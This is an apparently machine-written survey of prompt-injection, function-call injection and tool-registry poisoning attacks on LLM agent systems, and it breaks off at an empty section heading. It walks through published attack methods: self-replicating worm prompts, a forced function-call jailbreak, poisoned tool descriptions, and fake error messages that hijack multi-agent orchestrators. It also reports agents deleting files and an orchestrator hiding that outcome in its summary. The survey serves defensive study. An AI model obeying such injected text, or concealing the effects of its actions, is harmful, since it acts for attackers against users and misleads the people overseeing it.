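# Function-call injection and tool-registry poisoning in LLM agent systems

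## How an orchestration layer turns model text into function calls

Function-call injection and tool-registry poisoning are attacks on software agents that run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM by itself only produces text. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, which are programs that do things like search the web, read a file or send an email. The software that connects them is called the orchestration layer, or orchestrator. It gives the model a list of tools, scans the model's output for function calls (structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments), runs those calls, and passes the results back to the model or on to other software.

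In function-call injection, an attacker puts text where the model or the orchestrator will read it, causing the orchestrator to make a call the attacker chose. This is usually indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page. In registry poisoning, the attacker adds, alters or takes over an entry in the list the agent gets its tools from, so that the agent loads a hostile description or code. Both attacks work largely through the agent's normal process for loading and calling tools.

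### One request, start to finish

Suppose an agent has two tools: `get_weather`, which takes a location, and `send_email`, which takes an address and a body. A user types, "What is the weather in Oslo? Email it to me."

Before the model sees the request, the orchestrator loads the tools from a registry, which may be just a configuration file on the user's laptop. Each tool has a name, a plain-language text and a schema for its arguments (for example, the location is a required string), which together make up the tool description. The orchestrator then adds the descriptions to the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, functions are "injected into the system message", the block of standing instructions for the model, and count as input like any other text. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar process,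 in which the interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer wrote.

A tool description sits beside the developer's own instructions and strongly influences the model. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. The model does not see the tool's code. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a library for running open models, describes a converter that prepares a function for the model by keeping its name, arguments, argument types and written documentation, and ignoring the code inside it. The model therefore picks `get_weather` based on what somebody wrote about it, and cannot check before the call whether the code does something else.

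Next the model writes its call. In Hugging Face's example, a model asked about the temperature in Paris writes a small JSON object (JSON is a common text format for structured data) between an opening and a closing tag. For Oslo, the object would name `get_weather` and set the location to "Oslo, Norway". The function has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

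A parser then has to find the call in the model's output. The *Tool Calling* documentation for vLLM, a program that serves open models, lists more than twenty parsers because model families write their calls differently. The parser for the xLAM family accepts a bare JSON array, JSON in a code block, JSON inside reasoning tags, or JSON between tool-call tags. The Llama 3.2 models don't mark where a call begins. In vLLM's automatic mode, the model writes freely and the parser extracts calls from the raw text, including calls with malformed arguments.

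Constrained decoding is stricter because the serving software only lets the model write text that keeps the call valid under the schema. OpenAI offers this as "strict mode". vLLM does it when the developer forces a call, but in automatic mode it accepts the `strict` setting without enforcing it. Constrained decoding guarantees only the call's structure, so a valid call can still send an email to the wrong person.

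The dispatcher takes the parsed call and runs the matching function. OpenAI's short sample dispatcher runs the weather function with the given arguments if the name is `get_weather`, does the same with the email function if the name is `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. It doesn't check why the model produced the call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found the same gap in four finished desktop applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline), which ran the tools a model returned without independently verifying the tool or its arguments. One example was a tool that no longer existed except in the conversation history. Such applications ask the user to confirm each call by default, but they also offer an auto-run mode that skips confirmation.

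Suppose the weather service returns "3 °C, light rain". The orchestrator appends this result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation, including the original messages and the call, back to the model. In Anthropic's format, the result goes in a message with the user's role. The model then emits a second call, to `send_email`, with the weather in the body. The dispatcher runs that call and the model receives a confirmation. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message to the user that contains no call. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and may execute several calls before the developer's program receives anything.

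An outside service wrote the body of that email, and the user did not see it before it became an argument. If the service had returned an instruction instead of a temperature, the instruction would have entered the model's context the same way.

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, have a compact notation for all this. A tool T has a name, a description and typed arguments a₁ to aₙ. A call C is a tool plus a value for each argument:

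C = ⟨T, {a₁ = v₁, …, aₙ = vₙ}⟩

With M for the model and H for the orchestrator, one pass through the loop is:

input → M → C → H → T → output

The Oslo request takes two passes, and in each one text becomes action at the step from C to H. The first call is ⟨get_weather, {location = "Oslo"}⟩. Its output is added to M's input, and M then produces ⟨send_email, {to = the user's address, body = "3 °C, light rain"}⟩.

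Ananto and colleagues argue that conforming to the schema doesn't make a call trustworthy, and that tools should treat the arguments as untrusted when they run. Many tools don't do this. The team verified security bugs in about one in ten tools (343 of 3,405) on 273 open-source servers. In a typical bug of this sort, a file tool's description says it stays inside one folder, but its code will open paths outside that folder.

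### One stream of tokens

The model can't simply tell a temperature from an instruction, partly because it receives both in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that every chat model only continues such a sequence, even though a chat looks like a series of separate messages. The chat template creates the sequence by joining the messages and inserting markers that open and close the system, user, assistant and tool turns.

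Models learn these markers in training, and the markers vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct uses bracketed tags around each user message, while Zephyr-7B labels every turn with a role. Many templates end with the marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

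The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the weather report all arrive in one stream. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) trace prompt injection to this arrangement in *Whispers in the Machine*. Only special tokens separate system instructions from user instructions, and training encourages the model to prioritize the system prompt but does not guarantee that it will. An LLM has no input reserved for data, whereas database software can keep a query separate from the values that fill it in.

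A passage's style may affect the role a model assigns to it more than the role markers do. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes experiments that measured how strongly models represent a passage as their own reasoning. Text written in the style of reasoning scored 85% on average inside the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% inside the markers for a user's message. The experimenters also put text in a user's style inside tool markers, where a command hidden in a tool result would appear, and style again outweighed the markers. Even if an orchestrator labels a web page correctly, the model may therefore treat part of it as the user's words.

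### Several agents

Larger systems split the work. One agent might look up the weather and another might handle mail, each with its own model and tools, and something has to decide whose turn it is. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, compare three arrangements:

- In a round robin, the agents act in an order fixed when the system starts. The weather agent goes, then the mail agent, then the weather agent again, whatever either of them reports.
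- With a central orchestrator, one agent knows about all the others and picks the next to act at each step. The path depends on what has come back so far, so the same request can take different routes.
- An orchestrator with a task ledger also picks the next agent, but it keeps a record of the task outside the conversation and checks progress against it. Magentic-One, one of the orchestrators in the AutoGen framework, works this way.

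In all three, each agent sees part of the history of what the others have reasoned and done.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish between data and metadata in these systems. Data is the content itself, such as "3 °C, light rain". Metadata describes how the work is going, and includes status reports, progress updates, and error messages such as "Lookup failed, the service needs a country name". The orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next. But metadata is also text, and it often comes from the same places as the data. A file can contain a sentence that looks just like an error message.

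A designer also cannot simply tell the system to disregard errors, because agents are useful largely because they can recover from them. *Tools* (2026), the specification page for tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard described below, recommends passing tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Its example is an error for a booking date in the past, which states the rule and today's date. An agent that acts on such corrections will also tend to act on false ones.

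In computer security, the resulting failure is called the confused deputy problem, a name from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. It is confused when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named the billing file in that directory as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote it. The same failure occurs in a multi-agent system when the weather agent reads a hostile page and reports back, and the orchestrator trusts the report. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request.

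### Protocols and registries

The Oslo agent needs an agreed way to discover and call tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a widely used standard for this. Its main development kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July announcement of a new version, Model Context Protocol (2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the orchestrator the "host". The host is the application the user has open, such as a chat program or a code editor. It keeps the full conversation, interacts with the model, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy.

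The host creates a client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates with exactly one server. This separation is convenient, but it is also a security measure, since the design calls for servers that can neither read the whole conversation nor see into one another. However, the host also gathers the tool descriptions from every server and, as Li and Gao describe, sends them to the model in a single request. Text from different servers therefore appears together in the model's context, even though the servers' connections are separate.

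Tools are offered by a server, which can be a small program on the user's machine or a remote service. A `tools/list` request returns the server's tool descriptions, and a `tools/call` request runs one of the tools. The list may change, and a server can notify clients when it does, so the description a user approved may differ from the one the model later receives. Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`. The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts add a prefix identifying the server, but warns that server names may not be unique either.

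A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. The project's March post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states that they are hints, which a client must not trust unless it trusts the server. The specification recommends, but does not require, human oversight: there "should" be a person able to refuse a call.

A registry is any list from which an agent system draws its tools. The simplest is a local configuration file that gives the command to start each local server or the address of each remote one. An organisation may also keep an internal library. If the library is large, the model can search it and load tools as needed, a feature OpenAI calls tool search. Public catalogues are registries too. Li and Gao, who collected 67,057 servers from six of them, call a catalogue centralised if it stores the server's files itself, as npm and Smithery do, and decentralised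 if it only links to files held elsewhere, as mcp.so and Pulse MCP do. A decentralised catalogue can still link to a page after the original owner has lost control of it.

MCP's official registry opened in preview in September 2025. It holds only metadata that points to packages hosted elsewhere, and it checks that whoever publishes under a name controls the matching GitHub account or web domain. The registry leaves scanning for malicious code to the package sites and to the marketplaces that copy its entries (Model Context Protocol, *The MCP Registry*). Under the moderation scheme announced at launch, users can report spam, impersonation or malicious code, and maintainers can then delist the entry (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Checking a publisher's identity makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't stop a publisher from writing a hostile description under their own name.

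Agent-to-agent protocols let agents find and use other agents, much as MCP lets them find and use tools. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. The first stable version, in March 2026, added signed cards. Much like a tool description, a card is an unfamiliar party's own account of what it offers. The Agentic AI Foundation also notes that A2A does not describe the tool calls an agent makes inside its own process, so the protocol does not show how an agent carries out a delegated task.

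### Where outside text can gain authority

An attacker who controls some text, and nothing else, has six places to put it to use:

- Tool results. The weather report re-enters the context as text, and the model may act on anything in it.
- Tool descriptions. These sit among the system's own instructions and are there before any tool runs, which is the opening for tool poisoning, an attack that researchers described in April 2025.
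- Registry entries. Whoever controls the entry decides which description and which code the agent loads.
- Messages between agents. An orchestrator relies on reports from its agents to decide what happens next, and control-flow hijacking (March 2025) works by planting false ones.
- Template markers. If outside text contains the tokens that open a new turn, and the software does not strip or escape them, the model may read a tool result as a message from the user or the system.
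- Parsed output. The parser recognises a format and has no record of where the words came from, so a model that merely copies out a piece of text in the right format may thereby make a call.

Studies of these attacks mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal defined by the study. The rate depends heavily on that definition. Evertz and colleagues use two definitions in one paper. In their worked example, an attack succeeded if the agent emailed a password to the attacker, which happened in 99% of 200 attempts on two Llama models. Their general definition counts a leak whenever the secret appears in a message that the attacker can observe, with no email required. Another study might count any call to the wrong tool, even one that fails.

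The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Both 10% and 65% accurately describe that attack. Some experiments are not meant to estimate a success rate. Li and Gao repeated each of theirs five times to show that an attack was feasible, and they make no wider statistical claim.

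Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements that do not capture what they should. Their running example is jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. Studies of tool attacks also differ in the tools available, the orchestrator and its permissions. If one study reports an attack success rate of 60% and another reports 30%, the second may simply have used a stricter scorer. These rates are most informative when they come from the same experiment, with the tasks and scoring held fixed while the model or the defence changes.

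## 2023 and 2024: injected text starts to trigger tool calls

### Retrieved text as code

Until early 2023, prompt injection mostly meant a user attacking a chatbot from within their own conversation, to get around a content rule or read its system prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an attack open to anyone who can write text that another person's application will retrieve. The paper named this indirect prompt injection and compared it to running arbitrary code. If a model may obey anything it reads, having it read an untrusted page is much like running an untrusted program.

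The researchers tested this on a mock assistant built on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. It had tools for searching, fetching URLs, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content and did not touch any real system. In one demonstration, the assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks through the user's address book and forwards the email to the contacts in it. A mail assistant needs all of these function calls for ordinary use.

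When the model has tools, the same email can make it send mail in the user's name before the user has read anything, whereas without tools it could only make the model write something false or unpleasant, which the user may notice and ignore. Tools that only read can also leak data, because fetching a web address sends the site's owner whatever the model has written into that address. In another demonstration, the assistant saved part of the hostile text to its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, when the text began to influence it again.

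Greshake and colleagues also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They steered it with instructions in an HTML comment, which visitors to the page don't see. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed jailbreak text, but not when the same text came from a page. A similar attack on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was fragile and much less effective in larger programs. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is unclear how often such attacks would have worked in 2023. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for LLM applications.

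### Counting the attacks

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), released in March 2024, was the first benchmark for this attack on agents with tools. It combines each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Every request makes the agent fetch content that an outsider could have written. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the text of a review is an instruction to book an appointment.

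The test assumes the agent has already made the right first call, then gives it the hostile result and records its next action. For the 30 instructions that do direct harm, such as unlocking a door or sending money, the attack succeeds if that action is a call to the harmful tool. The other 32 steal data and need two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it to the attacker. The success rate excludes malformed outputs.

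GPT-4 failed in 23.6% of cases when run with ReAct, a prompting style in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. When the attacker's text began with a stock command to ignore all previous instructions, GPT-4's failure rate rose to 47.0%. Claude 2's rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because the familiar phrase made the attack easier to detect.

In the data-theft cases, GPT-4 made the first hostile call 32.7% of the time. Once it had the data, it sent the data to the attacker in 97.7% of cases.

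Versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for function calling did much better, at 6.6% without the stock order and 7.1% with it. The 24% therefore applies to one way of connecting a model to tools, and native function calling was already safer in 2024. However, Zhan and colleagues tested only two fine-tuned models and made no serious effort to optimise the attack.

Three months later, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published a harder test, *AgentDojo*, which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has to choose its own tools and finish the user's job while some of the tool results carry injections. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment, for example whether money has moved. The researchers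 avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports that attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, but its detailed tests on GPT-4o found higher rates. A generic message saying that an important task must come first worked in 45.8% of cases, and in 47.7% when it correctly named the user and the model. Wrong guesses at the names cut the rate by about half. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the tools return, the success rate reached 92%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker models often fail to complete the attacker's task even after accepting it.

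The best defence tested had the model pick the tools it would need before it saw any outside data. An agent with only a tool for reading email cannot send any. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the user's own task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17% of cases.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes over 900 combinations of tasks, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which outside text sometimes contains helpful instructions. A defence that ignored every instruction in a tool result could do well on AgentDojo but badly on AgentDyn.

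### Harm inside the arguments

Models also write the arguments of a function call. In July 2024, *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, by Wu, Gao and colleagues, used these arguments to draw out material that models refuse to produce in chat. This is a jailbreak by the model's own user, who defines the function, and it involves no third party.

The "jailbreak function" is presented as a tool for writing fiction. It has one required argument, described as a long passage containing the harmful text. Developer interfaces let the caller force a model to use a particular function, so the user's message only has to request the call. The model then has to fill in the argument, which is where it writes the harmful text.

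Wu and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on six models and reported an average success rate of over 90%, allowing up to five tries per request and using GPT-4 as the judge. Their results average 97% across the six models with five tries and 85% with one. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack succeeded on the first try only 58% of the time.

Their two main explanations are that safety training had concentrated on chat replies and covered function arguments less well, and that a model forced to make a call cannot refuse. They tested the first by pasting the same material into an ordinary chat, and the second by leaving the function in place but letting the model decide whether to call it.

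| Model | Forced call | Optional call | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

Moving to chat also removes the compulsion, so the chat test does not isolate the effect of training. The middle column, where the models were free to decline, helps separate the two. Compulsion seems to explain nearly all of the difference for GPT-4o. Claude and Gemini still complied about a third of the time when they could decline, and almost never in chat, which suggests that their training covered arguments less well than replies. Google's safety filter also had a gap. It stopped about a third of the requests when Wu and colleagues tried two other jailbreaks, but none when the harmful text was in an argument.

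A warning at the end of the function's description cut the attack's success rate to zero on all three models. The same warning at the end of the user's message left the rate at 50% on GPT-4o. In that test, at least, the warning influenced GPT-4o more when it was in the tool description than when it came from the user.

Function-calling models have not all become safer since then. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested four small open models by inserting a fake order from an administrator into user queries. The order told the models to call a destructive function. Three obeyed in 56% to 94% of cases, and the fourth, IBM's Granite 3.3, never did.

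### Text that copies itself

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Greshake and colleagues had already sketched a worm made of text, an email that their assistant forwarded. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi developed the idea into Morris II, named after the first internet worm.

Its core is a self-replicating prompt. Write G for the model, x for the prompt, w and y for whatever text surrounds it, and ‖ for joining pieces of text together. Then:

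G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The model's output contains something the attacker wants, such as private data, plus the prompt itself, ready for the next model.

The output still has to reach another model, and Cohen and colleagues showed two ways this can happen. The first targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they retrieve old messages to help draft replies. The assistant stores the attacker's email in its database. When a later email arrives, the assistant may retrieve the attacker's email, and the model then copies the attacker's prompt into its reply along with personal details from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stores that reply. The second targets applications that use the model's output to determine what to do with a message. A prompt embedded in an image makes the application forward the message immediately.

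Nobody has to click on anything in either case. Cohen and colleagues ran these experiments on their own laptops, in an email program they had written, using their own mail and three models (Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA).

In a later version, Cohen (2025) reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the updated tests used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. The paper also notes that the attack depends on the application automatically filing, retrieving and processing mail, and that nobody had observed such a worm on public email systems.

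Morris II spreads between different people's assistants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) examined whether text could spread the same way among the agents of a single system, most of which never see outside content. Their prompt has four parts: an order to drop the current task, jobs for particular agents, a space for collected data, and an order to repeat the whole prompt. For example, an agent that reads web pages encounters a hostile page and repeats the prompt in its output. A second agent, which manages a database, adds customer records and passes the prompt on. A coding agent then writes code that sends the records to the attacker. Lee and Tiwari counted this kind of attack as a success only if all three agents did their part.

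The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user instructions. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, the self-copying prompt outperformed a non-copying version by 13.92% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. For data theft in longer chains where every agent could see all the messages, the non-copying prompt did better by 8.48% on average, probably because copying added a step that each agent could get wrong. Where agents saw only part of the history, success fell by about 20%, but the non-copying prompt struggled to get past the second agent at all.

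GPT-3.5 resisted the infection better overall than GPT-4o, largely because it more often mixed up the injected instructions or copied them incorrectly. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile text (66% of failed attacks, against 9% for GPT-3.5). Lee and Tiwari conclude that a stronger model recognises more attacks but does more damage when it misses one, much as AgentDojo's results suggested.

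They also tested the prompt in a simulated town, where agents met in random pairs and one was infected from the start. It reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 by about turn 11. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained. The spread depended on manipulating the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only its three highest-scoring memories, and a model scored their importance. The prompt asked for the highest importance score, which raised the score GPT-4o gave it from 1.94 to 10. Without that request, the infection died out after three turns.

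Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Labelling alone cut attack success by only 5%, but it stopped every attack they tried when combined with a special symbol that distinguished agents' text from the user's. The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after they adapted the prompt to it.

Later findings are mixed. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that stronger Claude models tend to treat self-spreading text as harmful without being told to, and that a short warning protects other models, though a cleverer prompt might evade it. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a complete chain of infection in a production-scale agent ecosystem, where agents mistook the attacker's orders for routine coordination updates. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) criticizes both 2024 attacks for not persisting from one session to the next. That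 criticism seems fair for Prompt Infection but less so for Morris II, whose prompt stays in the victim's mail database.

### Hostile tools on the list

All the injections so far arrived in content that an agent read. In December 2024 Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024), put the attacker on the tool list. They worked with ToolBench, a collection of over 16,000 real programming interfaces. No model can read that many descriptions at once, so a retriever picks a few for each request. It turns the request and each description into vectors, q and d, and ranks the tools by cosine similarity:

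cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A hostile tool succeeds only if the retriever selects it, the model calls it, and its response changes what the model does next. To get their tool retrieved, Wang and colleagues added a string of characters to its description and adjusted the string until the description was highly similar to their target requests. A rival method got its tools retrieved more often (63% against 42% for requests about YouTube), but the model called them less often because it selects tools by how well they suit the job, not by how closely their wording matches the request.

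The attack had two stages. In the first, hostile tools took the user's request as an argument, which let the attacker collect real requests. In the second, the attacker used those requests to retarget the tools, which then returned claims that competing tools had failed or instructions to call a tool the attacker favoured.

The theft rate peaked at 91.67%, for requests about stocks on GPT-4o mini with a general-purpose retriever. With a retriever trained to find tools, it was 56.25%. The second stage succeeded 100% of the time in some settings, but only among requests where the model had already called the hostile tool. One of those 100% rates, for new requests about YouTube, applies to at most the 38.6% of requests that reached the second stage.

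Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker favorable conditions. They added one hostile tool for every request in their training set, and their best results assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the retriever. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, the retriever selected the hostile tools for only 5% to 26% of new requests. They acknowledge that someone inspecting the tools might detect them and that a strict platform might reject them.

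Dolcetti and colleagues later tried a blunter version, adding an order to every description on a short list of functions that included the hostile one. It worked in 12% to 95% of cases. Granite 3.3, which had never followed the fake order in a user's message, followed it 51% of the time when it was in the descriptions. Its predecessor, Granite 3.2, followed the order more often in the message (56%) than in the descriptions (12%).

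### What researchers were trying to stop

At the end of 2024, most researchers saw the problem as one model reading one bad instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues expected that stopping stronger attacks would take significant breakthroughs in models' ability to tell instructions from data. Instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank its developer's instructions above outside content, aimed to improve this ability. Lee and Tiwari complained that research on prompt injection had concentrated on single agents. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, surveyed work published mainly between 2022 and 2025 and rated prompt-level defences as well established, but research on the risks of interacting agents as still largely exploratory. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* then catalogued 14 routes of attack specific to multi-agent systems. On a six-agent test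 system, these attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time without defences and 4.2% with them.

Making models ignore instructions in third-party text was a sensible place to start, because a model that always did so would have defeated nearly every third-party attack of 2023 and 2024, including Morris II. But the benchmarks built around this idea treated the tool list as trusted. In InjecAgent, an attacker could write the dentist review that a tool fetched, but not the tool's description.

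## March 2025: hostile content redirects a multi-agent orchestrator

In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues showed that a group of agents can carry out an attacker's request even when each agent, tested separately, resists injection or refuses to do harm. Their attack, control-flow hijacking, targets the orchestrator's decision about which agent acts next. At worst, the attacker's code runs on the user's device.

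### Replacing the rest of the run

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow from one agent to another means the first can pass messages or work to the second. Each run produces an action trace, an ordered list of what the agents did.

For example, a small office system might have an orchestrator, a file agent whose only tool is `read_file`, and a script agent whose only tool is `run_script`. A user asks for a summary of some meeting notes. In the expected trace, the orchestrator calls the file agent, which reads the notes and returns them, and the orchestrator then writes the summary. This job doesn't use the script agent, but the graph still has an arrow to it because other jobs need scripts.

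Now suppose an agent reads hostile content at step k of a run that should have n steps. The attacker cannot change the first k actions, which have already happened, but the hijack replaces everything after them:

(a₁, …, aₖ, aₖ₊₁, …, aₙ) → (a₁, …, aₖ, bₖ₊₁, …, bₘ)

The new actions follow existing arrows, so the attacker needs no extra connection and no permission that the system lacks. The attacker's options depend on which agents can be reached from the one that read the text. In the office system, the script agent is two arrows away from the file agent, through the orchestrator.

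A hijack only requires the file agent to report what it found, which is its job. An ordinary indirect injection has to make the agent that reads it misuse its own tools, which would achieve little here because the file agent can only read files. The text also doesn't have to copy itself from agent to agent, as it does in Prompt Infection.

In some frameworks, one agent hands control to another through a function call. Google's Agent Development Kit provides a `transfer_to_agent` tool for this purpose, according to *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a set of demonstrations by the security company Trail of Bits. In such a system, control-flow hijacking is function-call injection, because the hostile text causes a transfer call. The agent that receives the transfer then makes the harmful call.

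### A false error report

One way to hijack a run is to disguise the hostile text as an error. In the office system, the attack would go like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of `notes.txt`, a file that came from outside the organisation.
2. The orchestrator asks the file agent to read it.
3. The file contains no notes. Its text is laid out like an error message, which states that the notes cannot be opened yet and offers a script as the remedy.
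4. The file agent reports this to the orchestrator. It has made one call, to `read_file`, which was the correct one.
5. The orchestrator now has what looks like a failed step and a way to fix it. It assigns the script to the script agent.
6. The script agent receives an instruction from the orchestrator, whose instructions it is there to follow, and calls `run_script`.

The request came from a stranger's file but reached the script agent as an order from the orchestrator. This is the laundering that Triedman and colleagues describe. The script agent might have refused the same script if its source had been included, but the handover omitted it.

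When one agent hands a task to another, it can fail to pass on the task's limits as well as its origin. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the rule that the job is read-only. The sub-agent holds a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. The service can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that an email caused the call or that the user had authorised only reading.

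*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to implicit trust, in which a high-privilege agent accepts a low-privilege agent's message without checking whether the sender had the authority to make the request. A stronger login check would not help with the invoices, because every party in the chain was who it claimed to be.

### How often it worked

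Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using four models and running ten trials of each variant. With GPT-4o, attacks delivered through the web made the system run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded in every trial.

Older injection templates, which give the model a direct order, had success rates near zero in the same tests. The models and permissions were the same, so the difference came from the text. The systems often acted on injected text when it instead gave an account of what had gone wrong.

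The low success rate of older templates is weak evidence that agents resist direct orders in general. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When NIST's AI centre wrote new attacks for that model, the success rate rose sharply. Direct orders might also have succeeded more often if an attacker had spent as long on them as Triedman's team spent on error messages.

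For the "web redirect", one of the web attacks, the printed averages run from 45% to 64% across the orchestrators, but simple means of the four models' rates run from 49% to 77%. The rates for particular combinations are safer to quote, though ten trials is a small number. A variant with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time.

### Why a refusal did not stop the run

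In some runs, the system ran the code even though an agent had recognised it as harmful or refused to help with it. This is perhaps the paper's most important result, because a developer who tested those agents one by one would have concluded that they were safe.

A refusal stops only the agent that refuses. The orchestrator receives it as a message that a step was not completed, and orchestrators are designed to look for another way to complete it. A warning may also fail to stop an attack. If the file agent reports that a file contains a suspicious script and includes the script, the orchestrator has both the warning and the code. No rule in the software makes the warning block the `run_script` tool, so the orchestrator may still run the script, depending on how a model interprets the conversation.

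Adding an agent to check the work does not necessarily help either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python advice from a local web page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator, running on Minimax-M3, sent one sub-agent to fetch the page and another to verify the result. The first deleted the file and returned the advice. The second fetched the page independently, confirmed that the advice was accurate, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the missing file. Neither sub-agent relied on the other's work, but both read the same hostile page.

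### Hops and retries

A long chain of agents might seem safer, since each handover is a chance for the hostile request to be dropped or garbled. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, which treats every step as independent. If each agent passes the request on intact with probability r, the request survives n hops with probability

p = rⁿ

With r = 0.7, it survives three hops 34% of the time and six hops 12% of the time. But an orchestrator that meets an error will often try again, and an attacker can plant the same text in several files. If there are m attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

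1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Five attempts raise the success rate of the three-hop attack from 34% to 88%, and that of the six-hop attack from 12% to 47%. To have a 90% chance of success, the attacker needs six attempts against the three-hop chain and 19 against the six-hop chain. Doubling the length of the chain gives some protection because it roughly triples the number of attempts needed, but a system that retries automatically may make many of those attempts for the attacker.

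Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. Attempts tend to succeed or fail together, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, so retries help the attacker less than the formula predicts. Five tries raised the success rate of Wu and colleagues' function-argument jailbreak only from 85% to 97%, whereas independent tries would have raised it to over 99.9%.

Hops may also protect the system less than their number suggests. In simulations from *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), five models assigned to combine other agents' reports repeated a corrupted sub-agent's error in 751 of 757 trials, or about 99%. At that rate, a request would survive six hops about 95% of the time.

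### Rebuilding the attack, and testing newer systems

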